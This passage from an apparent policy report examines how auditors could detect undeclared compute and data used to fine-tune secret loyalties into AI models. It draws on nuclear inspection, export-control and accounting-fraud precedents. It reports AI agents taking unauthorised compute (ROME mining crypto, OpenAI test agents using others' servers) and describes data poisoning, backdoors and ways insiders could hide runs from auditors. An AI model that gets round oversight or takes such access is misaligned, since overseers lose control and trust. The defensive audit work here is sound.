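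The closest precedent comes from export control. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment of three men that American prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. The men are a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. All three are presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege that they had a company in Southeast Asia order AI servers as if for its own use and send them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025 alone.

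The manufacturer had a compliance team to prevent this. According to the indictment, the group gave the team false documents naming the intermediary as the end user, and staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

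The sales records may be the most instructive part for an auditor of AI developers. The manufacturer could have confirmed that a real company placed every order, but that confirmation would have been wrong about who used the servers. The replicas also mean that an auditor can't count working computers just by counting boxes.

An undisclosed fine-tuning run could take place on chips owned by an AI developer's subsidiary. The subsidiary can usually buy chips lawfully in its own name, without disguising the purchase, and an audit could miss them simply because nobody told the auditor about the subsidiary.

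### A partner lab that already has the weights

A partner lab already has the weights, chips, engineers and budget for an undisclosed fine-tuning run, so nobody has to take a copy of the weights. Two or three people could carry out the run. Getting the resulting checkpoint back to the developer is harder, because somebody there has to accept it from outside and put it into a release, either as a participant or without realising what it contains.

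Both organisations should have records of every transfer, and the auditor can compare them. The partner's job logs are also useful because the developer can't edit them. If the agreement described two days of fine-tuning but the logs showed that the partner's cluster spent nine days on the model, the auditor could ask what the other seven days were for. The partner may have no duty to answer unless the contract gives the auditor a right to that information.

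An auditor would look hardest at a checkpoint returned without an account of how the partner trained it, or at a partner that shares owners or directors with a plausible principal. This arrangement is the most speculative of the five because the mining and export cases contain no parallel to it.

### A side account or a paid fine-tuning service

Only one person has to know about a fine-tuning run on a personal cloud account. The cloud company holds the account records under a private individual's name, and the bank holds the records of card payments. An auditor hired to examine the developer normally has no right to see either. The traces the auditor can reach are in the developer's logs of who read the weights and what left the network.

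A paid fine-tuning service trains a model on examples that the customer uploads. If the service charged $3 per million tokens, a run of ten million tokens would cost $30. The service holds better evidence than a company that rents out bare machines, because it receives the training file. How long it keeps the file depends on its terms.

When customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service, the altered copy stays on the developer's machines under a customer's account. An insider would have to move it into the release process, so an auditor can check whether any released checkpoint came from a customer's account. If another company runs the service, someone would have to upload the developer's weights to it. That would create another copy of the weights, and the other company would have a record of it.

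An auditor would have grounds to pursue an individual after finding that someone had downloaded weights in bulk when their work didn't require it, or that a released checkpoint's immediate predecessor was missing from the developer's training records.

### Computing that no person authorised

In all the cases so far, at least one person knows about the run. If an AI agent obtains computing power without instructions, auditors may have nobody to interview. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found its agent ROME attempting to mine cryptocurrency during training without being asked to. The agent also opened a hidden connection from inside the system to an outside computer. Security alarms alerted the team. The team had set aside the chips for training, so an inventory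 would have listed them, and only their use was unauthorised.

In a more serious case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing ran code on other companies' machines. They used servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and a customer's workspace at the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating separately and connected the two incidents by comparing their findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

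Neither account describes an agent training a model on the computing power it had taken. But if an auditor had asked OpenAI in mid-July which outside machines its agents were using, OpenAI could have given an honest but wrong answer. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned agents among the possible attackers, since an agent that helps build its successor would have opportunities to tamper with the successor's training.

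### Outside machines that only prepare the data

Outside computing can influence a model without access to its weights. Suppose an employee rents a chip, uses an openly available model to write 6,000 conversations that favour a politician, and adds them to the data for the developer's next official fine-tuning run. No weights leave or enter the developer's systems. The official run takes place on declared machines, lasts for its declared number of hours and produces a properly signed checkpoint. The auditor therefore finds no discrepancy in the compute accounts or the history of the weights.

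The outside part of this needs very little computing. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a third of the figure for training. For nine million tokens, about what 6,000 conversations contain, and a model with 32 billion parameters, the sum is:

2 × 32 billion × 9 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

At 400 trillion operations a second, that would take 24 minutes on one chip. Generation usually runs well below training speed, but even at a tenth of the speed it would take only four hours. The employee might use much more compute to test and improve the examples, which is the use of outside chips that *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes. Even so, an auditor is unlikely to find the machine and would do better to look for the file.

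The file has to enter the developer's systems through an interface that the developer controls, and the attacker can leave traces there in logs, in the data and in the history of code changes. The essay argues that this gives the defender an advantage. It cites an experiment in which auditors worked out a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. The number of people who would have to know depends on how the developer handles its data, and it could be just one if a single person can add a file without review.

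Outsiders can also try to change a model by planting training data, but they have less control than insiders. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used in training its R1 model. Users could afterwards exploit the planted text to get around the model's safety guardrails. In this public case, data prepared elsewhere changed a released model, though it did not instil a loyalty. Someone who poisons public text can't be sure that it will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. An insider who works on fine-tuning data can study the filters first, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than text from the internet.

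A small amount of poisoned material can be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, did so in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoning at this early stage of training could instil a sophisticated loyalty, which may need more precise changes.

Data bought from a supplier or written by another model also creates a risk of subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires it. Reading the text would not help an auditor much. But according to Banerjee and Aarne, the effect works only if both models descend from the same base model. An outsider would therefore need some way to fine-tune a relative of the developer's model. An auditor who knows which model wrote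 each batch of data can concentrate on batches from models that an outsider could have fine-tuned in this way.

### Which records each actor could alter

An auditor can rely on a record only if the person who ordered the run couldn't change it. That person might be an employee acting alone, with a small group that includes an executive, or for the company as a whole. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines and weights, and attract less attention than executives do. Executives often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows.

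The table shows roughly what each could alter at a typical developer. The answers vary with how well the developer separates duties.

| Record | Who holds it | Lone employee | Group with an executive | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job names and experiment notes | Research team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and its history of changes | Data team | Files the employee maintains | Yes, if the executive can override review | Yes |
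| Logs of who copied the weights | Security team | Only if the employee administers them | Possibly | Yes |
| Register of chips and cloud accounts | Infrastructure team | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Payments and expense claims | Finance department | Own claims | Entries in the executive's budget | Yes, but the bank has its own copy |
| Cloud account and billing records | Cloud company | No | No | No |
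| Deliveries, leases and meter readings | Suppliers, landlords, power companies | No | No | No |
| Transfer and job logs at a partner | Partner lab | No | Only with the partner's help | Only with the partner's help |

The developer's own records are good evidence of whether a lone employee has hidden a fine-tuning run, as long as the records come from different departments. An engineer who can relabel a training job usually can't also edit the security team's logs and the finance department's ledger.

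A group that includes an executive is harder to deal with, because the auditor must find out what that executive controls before deciding which records to trust. In the export-control indictment, the people allegedly deceiving the compliance team included a member of the company's board. Storage that nobody can overwrite would prevent the group from altering the weights logs, but only for the period after the developer installed it.

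If the whole company is involved, every record it keeps is suspect. That leaves only the last three rows of the table and the bank's copy of the payments, and even those may be in an intermediary's name. But a company-wide scheme needs more participants than the others, and any participant could reveal it. The *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* essay adds that secret loyalties, unlike accidents of training, involve attackers with careers and freedom to lose, so a good chance of discovery may deter some of them.

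Auditors will seldom know in advance which kind of actor they face. Planning for concealment by the whole company is the cautious choice, but it leaves them the least evidence to work with. For the hypothetical developer's undisclosed run, the only surviving evidence might be a $240 cloud bill to a customer the auditor has never heard of.

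## What can the developer's own records and staff reveal?

A $240 cloud bill may leave traces inside the developer as well. If an engineer paid it with a company card, the finance department has the statement. If the weights left over the company network, the security team may have a log of the transfer. Neither department would see anything odd in its own record, so the auditor has to combine records from separate departments into one inventory.

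Auditors of AI developers already have instructions for checking a similar list, but of models. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors obtain a complete inventory of the models the developer built or modified during the audit period. They check it against training job logs, repositories of model designs and deployment systems. A training run on an undeclared machine would be missing from the job logs too, so the check would catch it only if someone noticed a deployed model with no matching training job.

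### Building the inventory from inside

The auditor begins by fixing a period. For a released model, a sensible period starts with the oldest checkpoint in its history and ends a few months after release, because bills arrive late. Staff then have to stop deleting logs and disposing of machines until the audit is over. After that the auditor can work through the records in roughly this order:

1. Hardware registers: the auditor collects every team's list of servers, including spare and retired ones, with serial numbers, delivery dates and locations.
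2. Cloud accounts: large cloud companies let a customer arrange accounts in a tree, with a master account at the root and each team's accounts as branches. The auditor exports the whole tree under each contract, including closed accounts.
3. Job-scheduler records: a scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its history covers machines that staff have since disconnected.
4. Identities: people log in with staff accounts, and programs log in with service identities. The auditor lists every identity that can start a machine or read the weights, and finds a person who answers for each service identity.
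5. Network links: private lines, remote connections and firewall rules show which outside sites the developer's systems can reach. Traffic records show where large transfers went.
6. Purchase ledgers and expense claims: these cover cloud invoices, card statements, reimbursements and free credits.
7. Leases and loan documents: these cover buildings, leased chips and equipment pledged as security. Lenders often want a schedule of the equipment they could seize, so a loan file may contain serial numbers.

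Each record has gaps that another may fill. The account tree contains only accounts that somebody attached to it, so it misses an account that an engineer opens with a work email address and a card, but the card statement shows the charge. The scheduler has no history for a server that never ran its software, but network or purchase records may show the server, since it needed a connection and somebody bought it.

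Security standards already require part of this work. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a control for inventories. An organisation that applies it lists every component of a system once and reviews the list at set intervals. The suggested details include date of receipt, cost, serial number, supplier and location, which an auditor can use to match a server to its invoice. Optional additions include automatic detection of unauthorised hardware and a named person responsible for each component. The CIS Controls, a shorter checklist from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, start with a hardware inventory.

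These standards were written for organisations that want to know what they own, so compliance doesn't prove to an auditor that an inventory is complete. The NIST inventory must include all components "within the system", but the organisation decides where the system ends. A developer could treat a research cluster as a separate system, keep a complete inventory of it, and never show that inventory to the auditor.

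Duplicate entries can also hide an unlisted server. Suppose the register for the invented developer's Cluster A has 125 lines and the auditor counts 125 servers. If two lines describe the same server, another server has no line. According to NIST, scanning a network that uses both the old and new internet addressing systems can produce such duplicates. The auditor should therefore match each server's serial number to the register rather than just compare totals.

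Rented machines are harder to list because they may exist for only a few hours. Many are virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical hardware, and NIST warns that these are invisible to the network when not in use. A weekly scan at a random time would have about a 3% chance of falling within a five-hour run (5 hours out of 168). Bills and logs of when each account created or deleted machines are better evidence of rented capacity than scans.

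Another NIST control covers information instead of equipment, and under it the organisation records where it stores and processes a chosen kind of information, who has access, and each change of location. A developer that applied this control to model weights could give the auditor a first list of the machines that pass the weights test, including those at partners.

### Testing in both directions

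An inventory may list a machine that doesn't exist or omit one that does, and the two errors need different tests. To check that listed machines exist, the auditor picks entries from the inventory and goes to find the servers. A missing server may seem to mean only that the developer has less compute than it declared, but it still needs an explanation because it may be running somewhere else. The auditor should also run a short job on each server found, because a box with the right label may be a replica, as in the export-control case.

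To find omissions, the auditor has to start from something other than the register. In a data hall, the auditor reads the serial number on a server in the rack and looks for it in the register. If the hall for Cluster A holds 127 working servers and the register lists 125, the auditor could find every registered server in the hall and still miss the other two. The table gives more examples of both tests.

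| Start from | Look for | If there is no match |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the hardware register | The server, in working order | Somebody may have moved it, sold it or never bought it |
| A server in the rack | Its line in the register | The server is unregistered |
| A cloud invoice | The account in the tree | Somebody opened an account outside the tree |
| A large outgoing transfer | The destination in the inventory | There may be a copy of the weights on an undeclared machine |
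| A service identity that can start machines | Its owner and the accounts it uses | An old program, or a hidden one, can still rent compute |
| Chips pledged in a loan | Their serial numbers in the register | A subsidiary or undeclared site may hold them |

Financial auditors have the same problem with debts, because a company that wants to look healthier can leave bills out of its accounts. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies, explains that sampling the recorded items can't reveal the omitted ones, so the auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omissions. It suggests looking at payments made after the accounts close, since a supplier whose December bill is missing from the books will still expect to be paid in January. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill calls this test a search for unrecorded liabilities.

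The method works for compute with little change. A fine-tuning run in June might produce a cloud bill in July that the developer pays in August. The auditor can trace the August payment to its invoice, and the invoice to a cloud account, to discover an account that is missing from the inventory.

### Why a sample of payments isn't enough

Suppose the developer made 20,000 payments to suppliers during the audit period. The auditor traces 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that every payment for computing leads to a registered machine or account.

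If 1% of the 20,000 payments had been for unregistered compute, a random sample of 300 would have missed all of them only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the share is no more than about 1%. Although that would be a respectable result in many audits, it still allows for up to about 200 of the 20,000 payments, and a secret run may need only one payment.

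If there was one hidden payment, the chance that the sample included it was 300 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5%. If a hidden account produced 12 monthly bills, the chance of picking at least one was about 17%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single hidden payment, the auditor would have to examine 19,000 of the 20,000 payments.

Sampling is a good way to find out whether a procedure usually works. If careless record-keeping had left 5% of the payments without a matching account, 300 random payments would almost certainly have included some of them. But a sample that size could easily miss a single transaction that somebody may have tried to hide.

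The PCAOB's standard allows auditors to sample when the time and cost of examining everything, weighed against the harm a wrong conclusion could do, justify accepting some uncertainty. Otherwise they have to examine everything, which the PCAOB says is seldom the case. Financial auditors do examine some items individually, such as those large enough to distort the accounts by themselves, but a $240 payment would never be large enough. In an audit for secret loyalties, the harm from missing a payment has almost nothing to do with its amount, so the auditor should match every payment.

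Checking the 20,000 payments is less work than it sounds. Suppose they went to 1,400 suppliers. Forty of these are known to sell or lease computing, and they received 2,600 payments, which software can compare with the inventory by account or contract number. Another 1,060 suppliers, such as caterers and travel agents, received 14,500 payments and have no plausible way to supply computing. The remaining 300 include consultants, universities and software resellers, any of which might have supplied computing, so someone has to read their 2,900 invoices. At five minutes each, that takes about 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person.

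The auditor should also treat each line on a card statement or expense claim as a separate item in the population, because a monthly payment to a card company may cover hundreds of purchases, one of which could be the cloud bill.

Even complete matching can fail. An invoice for "consulting" may include a week on the consultant's chips, and the auditor may not notice. The PCAOB uses the term nonsampling risk for the chance that an auditor looks at everything and still misses the problem. The auditor could thoroughly investigate a small random sample of the 1,060 suppliers judged irrelevant to see how often the original sorting was wrong. However, no test of payments will find computing that nobody paid for, such as free credits or a principal's own chips.

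### What inspectors found in South Africa

The closest completed precedent comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, and that approach failed in Iraq. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) draws on his work as an inspector to describe a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that the United States bombed in January 1991. The plant turned out to be a major undeclared producer of refined uranium ore, and the Americans had known about the uranium while the IAEA had not.

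Inspections after the war revealed more. During one, Iraqi staff removed material from sites after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. The IAEA reported that photographs supported a strong suspicion that the material came from undeclared uranium enrichment, the process that concentrates the type of uranium used in bombs. By the end of that inspection, the team had concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment programme.

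Completeness then became a separate goal. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations published by the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA staff recall debating whether a correct declaration was automatically complete and deciding that it wasn't.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. In an early test of this kind of verification, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how its team did this. South Africa first offered the operating records of a closed pilot plant. The team asked for more, and received accounting and operating records for two enrichment plants, records of past movements of material (including imports), and data on the pilot plant's electricity use from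 1980 onwards.

The team used these to calculate a balance for each plant. The uranium-235 that went in should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the depleted uranium left over. The amounts did not match at either plant. The pilot plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but they had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium because it had little financial value. A developer's records could have a similar weakness. Finance staff may track a billion-dollar lease closely while nobody tracks free cloud credits.

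The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions by September 1993. Its team had gone through many thousands of operating records and greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The team had also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and found this consistent with the declared amount. Compute accounting likewise compares capacity with declared use.

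The records could have been forged. PNNL's conversations describe how the inspectors took paper and ink samples to forensic laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's. The laboratories all arrived at the dates the inspectors expected. One inspector, who had reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, never doubted that the records were real, because the people who wrote them had habits he thought nobody could fake. An auditor can't use ink to date digital logs, and software can generate thousands of consistent entries in minutes.

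The inspectors were also lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since the rules required the country to keep them for only five years. A developer that deletes its logs on schedule could make the same reconstruction impossible without breaking any rule.

In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The 1992 check had come close to uncovering this but had missed it. Acting on information it had received, the team had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where it was told that the air force used a building for storage and as a workshop. The team found no evidence of a nuclear test there, which was accurate but incomplete. The IAEA's 1993 report records that South Africa had completed two shafts for nuclear tests at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977.

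The declared uranium inventory still seems to have been complete. South Africa had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the declared stock by 6 September 1991, ten days before its inspection agreement took effect. An inventory taken on one date could therefore be accurate without showing how the material had been used before. An AI auditor who lists only current machines would likewise miss how they had been used.

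The amount of highly enriched uranium did point to the past. In PNNL's account, the team's leader says South Africa had more than its research reactor could explain, and that the agency would have had to say so if the country hadn't spoken first. An auditor could similarly ask why a developer has more compute than its declared projects seem to need.

South Africa is a favourable case because its government wanted the inspectors to believe it. Kelley describes a standing invitation to visit any location associated with the weapons programme. It was agreed, however, that the inspectors wouldn't ask about the military systems for delivering the weapons or investigate foreign sources of supply. South Africa had been under sanctions, and disclosures about supply could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country. Kelley judges that neither restriction stopped the inspectors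 from reaching a conclusion. Excluding suppliers would weaken a compute audit more, because their records are among the few that the developer can't edit.

Uranium also lasts, so the inspectors could take samples and measure them years later. An hour of computing on a chip leaves no material to measure, and if the job log is gone, inspectors usually can't tell from the chip what it ran months earlier.

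Even with these advantages, the work took a long time. The agency reported in 1992 that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than declaring it complete. According to Kelley, it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and bounties

Staff may know about machines that no register lists. The IAEA's history of the South African weapons programme relied partly on official documents and interviews with senior staff at the sites involved. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also include interviews, beginning with the leaders of model development. For finding undeclared compute, it makes more sense to begin with less senior staff. A technician who repairs servers, a clerk who approves cloud bills or an engineer who configures network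 links may have handled part of a secret run without knowing what it was for.

The auditor should choose whom to interview, see people separately, and include some former staff. The auditor will probably learn more by asking about ordinary work than by asking about wrongdoing. For example, asking "Which account do you use when the main cluster is full?" may uncover an account that everyone on a team uses but nobody registered. The auditor can then check whether that account is in the inventory, as they would for a server or an invoice.

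Interviews may settle little when the people answering want to keep a secret. At Vastrap, the South African officials gave the inspectors access to the site and an innocent explanation of the building, and the inspectors had no document to check it against. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews as one of six layers in their scheme for verifying agreements between states. They consider interviews simple and well established, but not certain to work, because accomplices may lie undetected. Better lie detectors might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that these could be abused.

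Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes as another layer. These programmes would encourage staff to report violations privately and within a narrow scope, so that trade secrets don't become public. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, since they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

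The chance that someone reports an undeclared run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then about 92% if 50 people know, but just under 10% if two do. Baker and colleagues had in mind projects on thousands of chips, which need a large workforce. The run at the invented developer might need only one or two people, and whoever organised it would choose them for their loyalty.

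Reports about unregistered compute are worth rewarding, as well as reports about secret loyalties, because far more people can notice a server without an asset tag or a cloud bill with no project code than can know that somebody has tampered with a model. They can report what they notice without accusing a colleague, and most of it will turn out to be innocent.

A bounty could give employees a reason to report omissions. American securities and tax authorities pay informants a share of the money they recover, but that formula would fail here because a share of a $240 bill is worth very little, and a secret loyalty may produce no fine to share. A fixed reward for each confirmed omission would work better. It would have to exclude whoever opened or managed the account, or employees could create unregistered accounts and then report them for the reward. A short amnesty for teams that register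 their own forgotten machines would also remove an incentive to keep quiet.

There is little direct evidence on whether such a bounty would work for compute. It might fail because a well-paid researcher with valuable shares could lose much more by reporting than the reward would replace. Baker and colleagues also cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. Staff would be more likely to trust a legally protected channel that went straight to an outside auditor or regulator than one run by their managers. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that there are no unregistered machines, since the few people who know about them may not want to talk.

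### When the company writes its own records

The main objection to relying on this evidence is that the audited company produces most of the records and employs most of the witnesses. How serious this objection is depends on who ordered the secret run.

Internal records are most useful against a lone employee because different departments keep them. Matching payments still fails if the employee pays for an account privately, since the account then doesn't appear in the company's ledgers. Auditors must then rely on logs of weight access and outgoing transfers, if the developer kept them.

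A group that includes an executive could do more, such as telling the infrastructure team to leave a cluster off the register or keeping certain people away from interviews. The auditor can make this harder by taking data directly from the original systems instead of accepting managers' spreadsheets. Old backups also help, because the group may have changed the live register but not last year's copy. The auditor can also check minor records that an executive may not think about, such as repair tickets and insurance schedules. The more records the group has to alter, the more people it has to involve and the more likely it is to leave a contradiction.

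An internal audit department could continue this work between external audits. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe such a team in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. It reports to the board and could have access to staff interviews, logs and infrastructure. They cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so a yearly inventory could be out of date for about three releases. An internal team could instead check new accounts every month. But Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence than outside ones. If an executive under suspicion sits on the board, the audit team may be reporting to that person.

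If the whole company is involved in concealment, even a complete and consistent set of internal records proves little. Iraq was formally required to declare its nuclear material, but it left an enrichment programme out of its declarations, so they gave inspectors no reason to visit it. Contradictions in internal records can still expose a careless company, and a whistleblower may come forward.

The weight an auditor can give a clean result depends on who might have organised an off-book run, as an invented example shows. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of such a run at 2% before the audit. If the internal checks would catch 90% of runs by lone employees, a clean result lowers the chance of one to about 0.2%. If they would catch only 10% of runs organised by the whole company, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1.8%.

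## What can suppliers and public filings confirm?

An auditor can learn more about a company-wide scheme from suppliers' records than from internal records, because the developer can't edit the suppliers' records. Financial auditors have a standard procedure for getting such evidence, called external confirmation. They get it directly from an outside party and keep the audited company out of the exchange.

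PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets the rules for confirmations in American audits. The auditor chooses which items to confirm and exchanges the request and answer directly with the outside party. Before sending the request, the auditor has to check that the address is right and that the recipient knows the facts. An answer from a different address, or without a signature, may be a sign that somebody intercepted it. If the outside party replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks it to resend the reply directly to the auditor. A spoken answer does not count. When no usable reply comes, the auditor has to follow up and then look for other evidence.

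An auditor can state a figure in the request and ask the outside party whether it is correct, or send a blank form for the party to fill in. According to the PCAOB, blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but fewer people return them because they take more work. Requests that need a reply only if the figure is wrong give much weaker evidence, since a missing reply could mean that nobody read the letter.

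For compute, the blank form can also reveal undeclared accounts. Suppose the invented developer has its second cloud account with the same company as its declared one. If the auditor asks whether the declared account had 100 chips in June, the cloud company will truthfully say yes. If the auditor instead asks for a list of every account the developer and its subsidiaries had in June, with the chip-hours on each, a truthful answer will include the second account. The standard also suggests that auditors who write to a bank about cash consider asking about loans and guarantees. An auditor writing to a cloud company could similarly ask about free credits, reserved capacity and fine-tuning services.

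### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had audited it for a decade. Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, but The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not check this with the bank between 2016 and 2018. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee, an outside firm that supposedly held the money on Wirecard's behalf. A person familiar with the details said that Wirecard had no relationship with OCBC and that the trustee had no such account there, so a direct request to the bank could have exposed the fraud.

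The Irish Times (2023) reports that the trustee nearly exposed the scheme in March 2016, when one of its directors issued a statement that left Wirecard's managers rushing to find an explanation. The director then told EY that he did hold the cash. This gave EY an answer from outside Wirecard, but EY still needed to check it with the bank. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in response to criticism of its work.

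Writing to the bank doesn't help if the company gives the auditor a false address for it. Before the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, it gave its auditors an address for a confirmation request. According to Fortune (2020), the address belonged to one of Parmalat's own lawyers.

EY argued that even very thorough procedures may miss a fraud involving several institutions. That is fair in general, but a weak excuse for not asking the bank. Someone auditing an AI developer could make a similar mistake with a reseller of cloud capacity, which can produce invoices and usage reports for machines it doesn't run. The auditor should write to the company that operates the machines, at an address found independently.

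### What each kind of supplier knows

The table covers the four kinds of supplier most likely to hold useful records. The details vary from contract to contract.

| Supplier | What it knows | What it can't see | What may stop it answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server sellers | Serial numbers, quantities, delivery addresses, repairs | Later resale, and what the chips compute | Confidentiality terms with the buyer |
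| Cloud companies | Account holder, payments, types of chip, hours of use | Code and training data, and sometimes who is behind the account | Customer contracts and privacy law |
| Data-centre landlords | Space, power capacity, deliveries, visitors | What runs on a tenant's machines, and often how many chips there are | Confidentiality and security terms in the lease |
| Lenders | Equipment pledged as security, loan terms, borrower's forecasts | Equipment with no loan against it | Bank secrecy law and loan agreements |

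A developer can remove many of these obstacles by signing a letter that allows its suppliers to answer the auditor. If it refuses to sign one for a particular supplier, the auditor should report the refusal. The letter covers only the developer's own contracts. If an intermediary bought the servers, the seller owes confidentiality to the intermediary, so the developer's consent doesn't free the seller to answer.

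Chips can also pass through several companies, such as a server manufacturer and a distributor, before they reach the developer. The chip designer may then know the serial numbers but not who ended up with the chips, so the auditor has to follow the numbers from one company to the next.

In the United States, a lender that takes equipment as security usually files a notice of its claim with a state office, and anyone can search these notices by the borrower's name. The notice may describe the equipment only in general terms, but it gives the auditor the name of a lender to write to. However, an auditor who doesn't know about a subsidiary won't know to search for its name.

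Some suppliers also have reasons to protect the developer. Under AS 2310, the auditor must consider what is known about an outside party's motives and independence when choosing whom to ask. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when an AI developer and its compute provider are the same firm or close partners. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell compute to Anthropic and own part of it. Their answers still have some value, since a false statement to an auditor would put a large business at risk, but the auditor should want a second source. When a developer runs its own data centres, there is no outside cloud company to ask, so the paper suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by a regulator.

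### What a cloud company can observe

Heim and colleagues gave an early account of what cloud companies know about their customers, based partly on published privacy policies and interviews with six providers. The companies hold names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses customers log in from, but customers can falsify much of this. The record of which chips a customer rented, and for how long, is very hard to falsify because the cloud company itself creates it for billing. Companies also monitor power use and traffic between machines, and some monitor how heavily each chip is used.

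Cloud companies usually design their services so that they can't inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. Their terms generally allow access only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels it. A cloud company could therefore confirm that an account used 16 chips for five hours, but not whether the customer was training a model to favour a politician or to write better code.

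Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. If two terabytes went into a small account and about the same amount came out the next day, someone may have brought in a large model and taken away an altered copy, though the data could also have been an ordinary dataset. If the run changed only a few of the model's weights, the outgoing file may be much smaller, so an auditor should ask about large incoming transfers even when nothing of similar size came out.

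Software can sometimes infer what kind of job a customer is running from chip activity and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 AI jobs in which such software identified which of ten model designs a job used with 95% accuracy. They caution that real customers' jobs are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a cloud company ran 100,000 small jobs in a month, that error rate would mean 5,000 wrong labels. Many innocent jobs would also be correctly labeled "fine-tuning".

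A cloud company can fairly easily add up a customer's use across its own data centres if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. Accounts opened with an engineer's work address, under a subsidiary's name or through a reseller may look like unrelated customers. Adding up use across several cloud companies is much harder, because each sees only the use of its own services and has commercial and legal reasons not to share that information.

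Heim and colleagues think this problem is manageable for the giant training runs that concern them. To keep each part of a next-generation run below a reporting threshold, a developer might have to spread it over more than ten providers, and few companies can supply compute on that scale. Their argument doesn't apply to secret loyalties, because a run of 80 chip-hours fits in one ordinary account and no provider would find its size unusual.

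### Suppliers the auditor hasn't heard of

An auditor can request confirmations only from suppliers it already knows about. Even if every cloud company in the developer's ledger answers accurately, the auditor may still miss one that billed someone else for the developer's compute.

The auditor can write to every large cloud company, whether or not the developer appears to use it. The request would list the developer's legal entities, former names, tax numbers and email domains, along with any sister companies and contractors that receive weights. Tax numbers and domains are more useful than names, which people can spell in several ways. The auditor should also ask each cloud company how it searched, since a reply of "no accounts found" means little if the company looked only for an exact match to one name.

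Suppose that the companies the auditor writes to would host 90% of hidden accounts, that there is an 80% chance of a full answer from any one of them, and that half of hidden accounts are in a name or domain on the list. If these chances are independent, the share of hidden accounts that the survey would find is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

In the earlier example, the auditor put the chance of an off-book run at 2%. A clean result from this survey would lower it to about 1.3%. Writing to more companies would raise the 90%, but a better list of names would help most.

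Companies that have never dealt with the developer have little reason to answer an auditor's questions. The developer can make cooperation a condition of its suppliers' contracts, but it can't compel other companies to cooperate. A regulator with legal powers would get more replies than a private auditor.

### Searching employees' personal accounts

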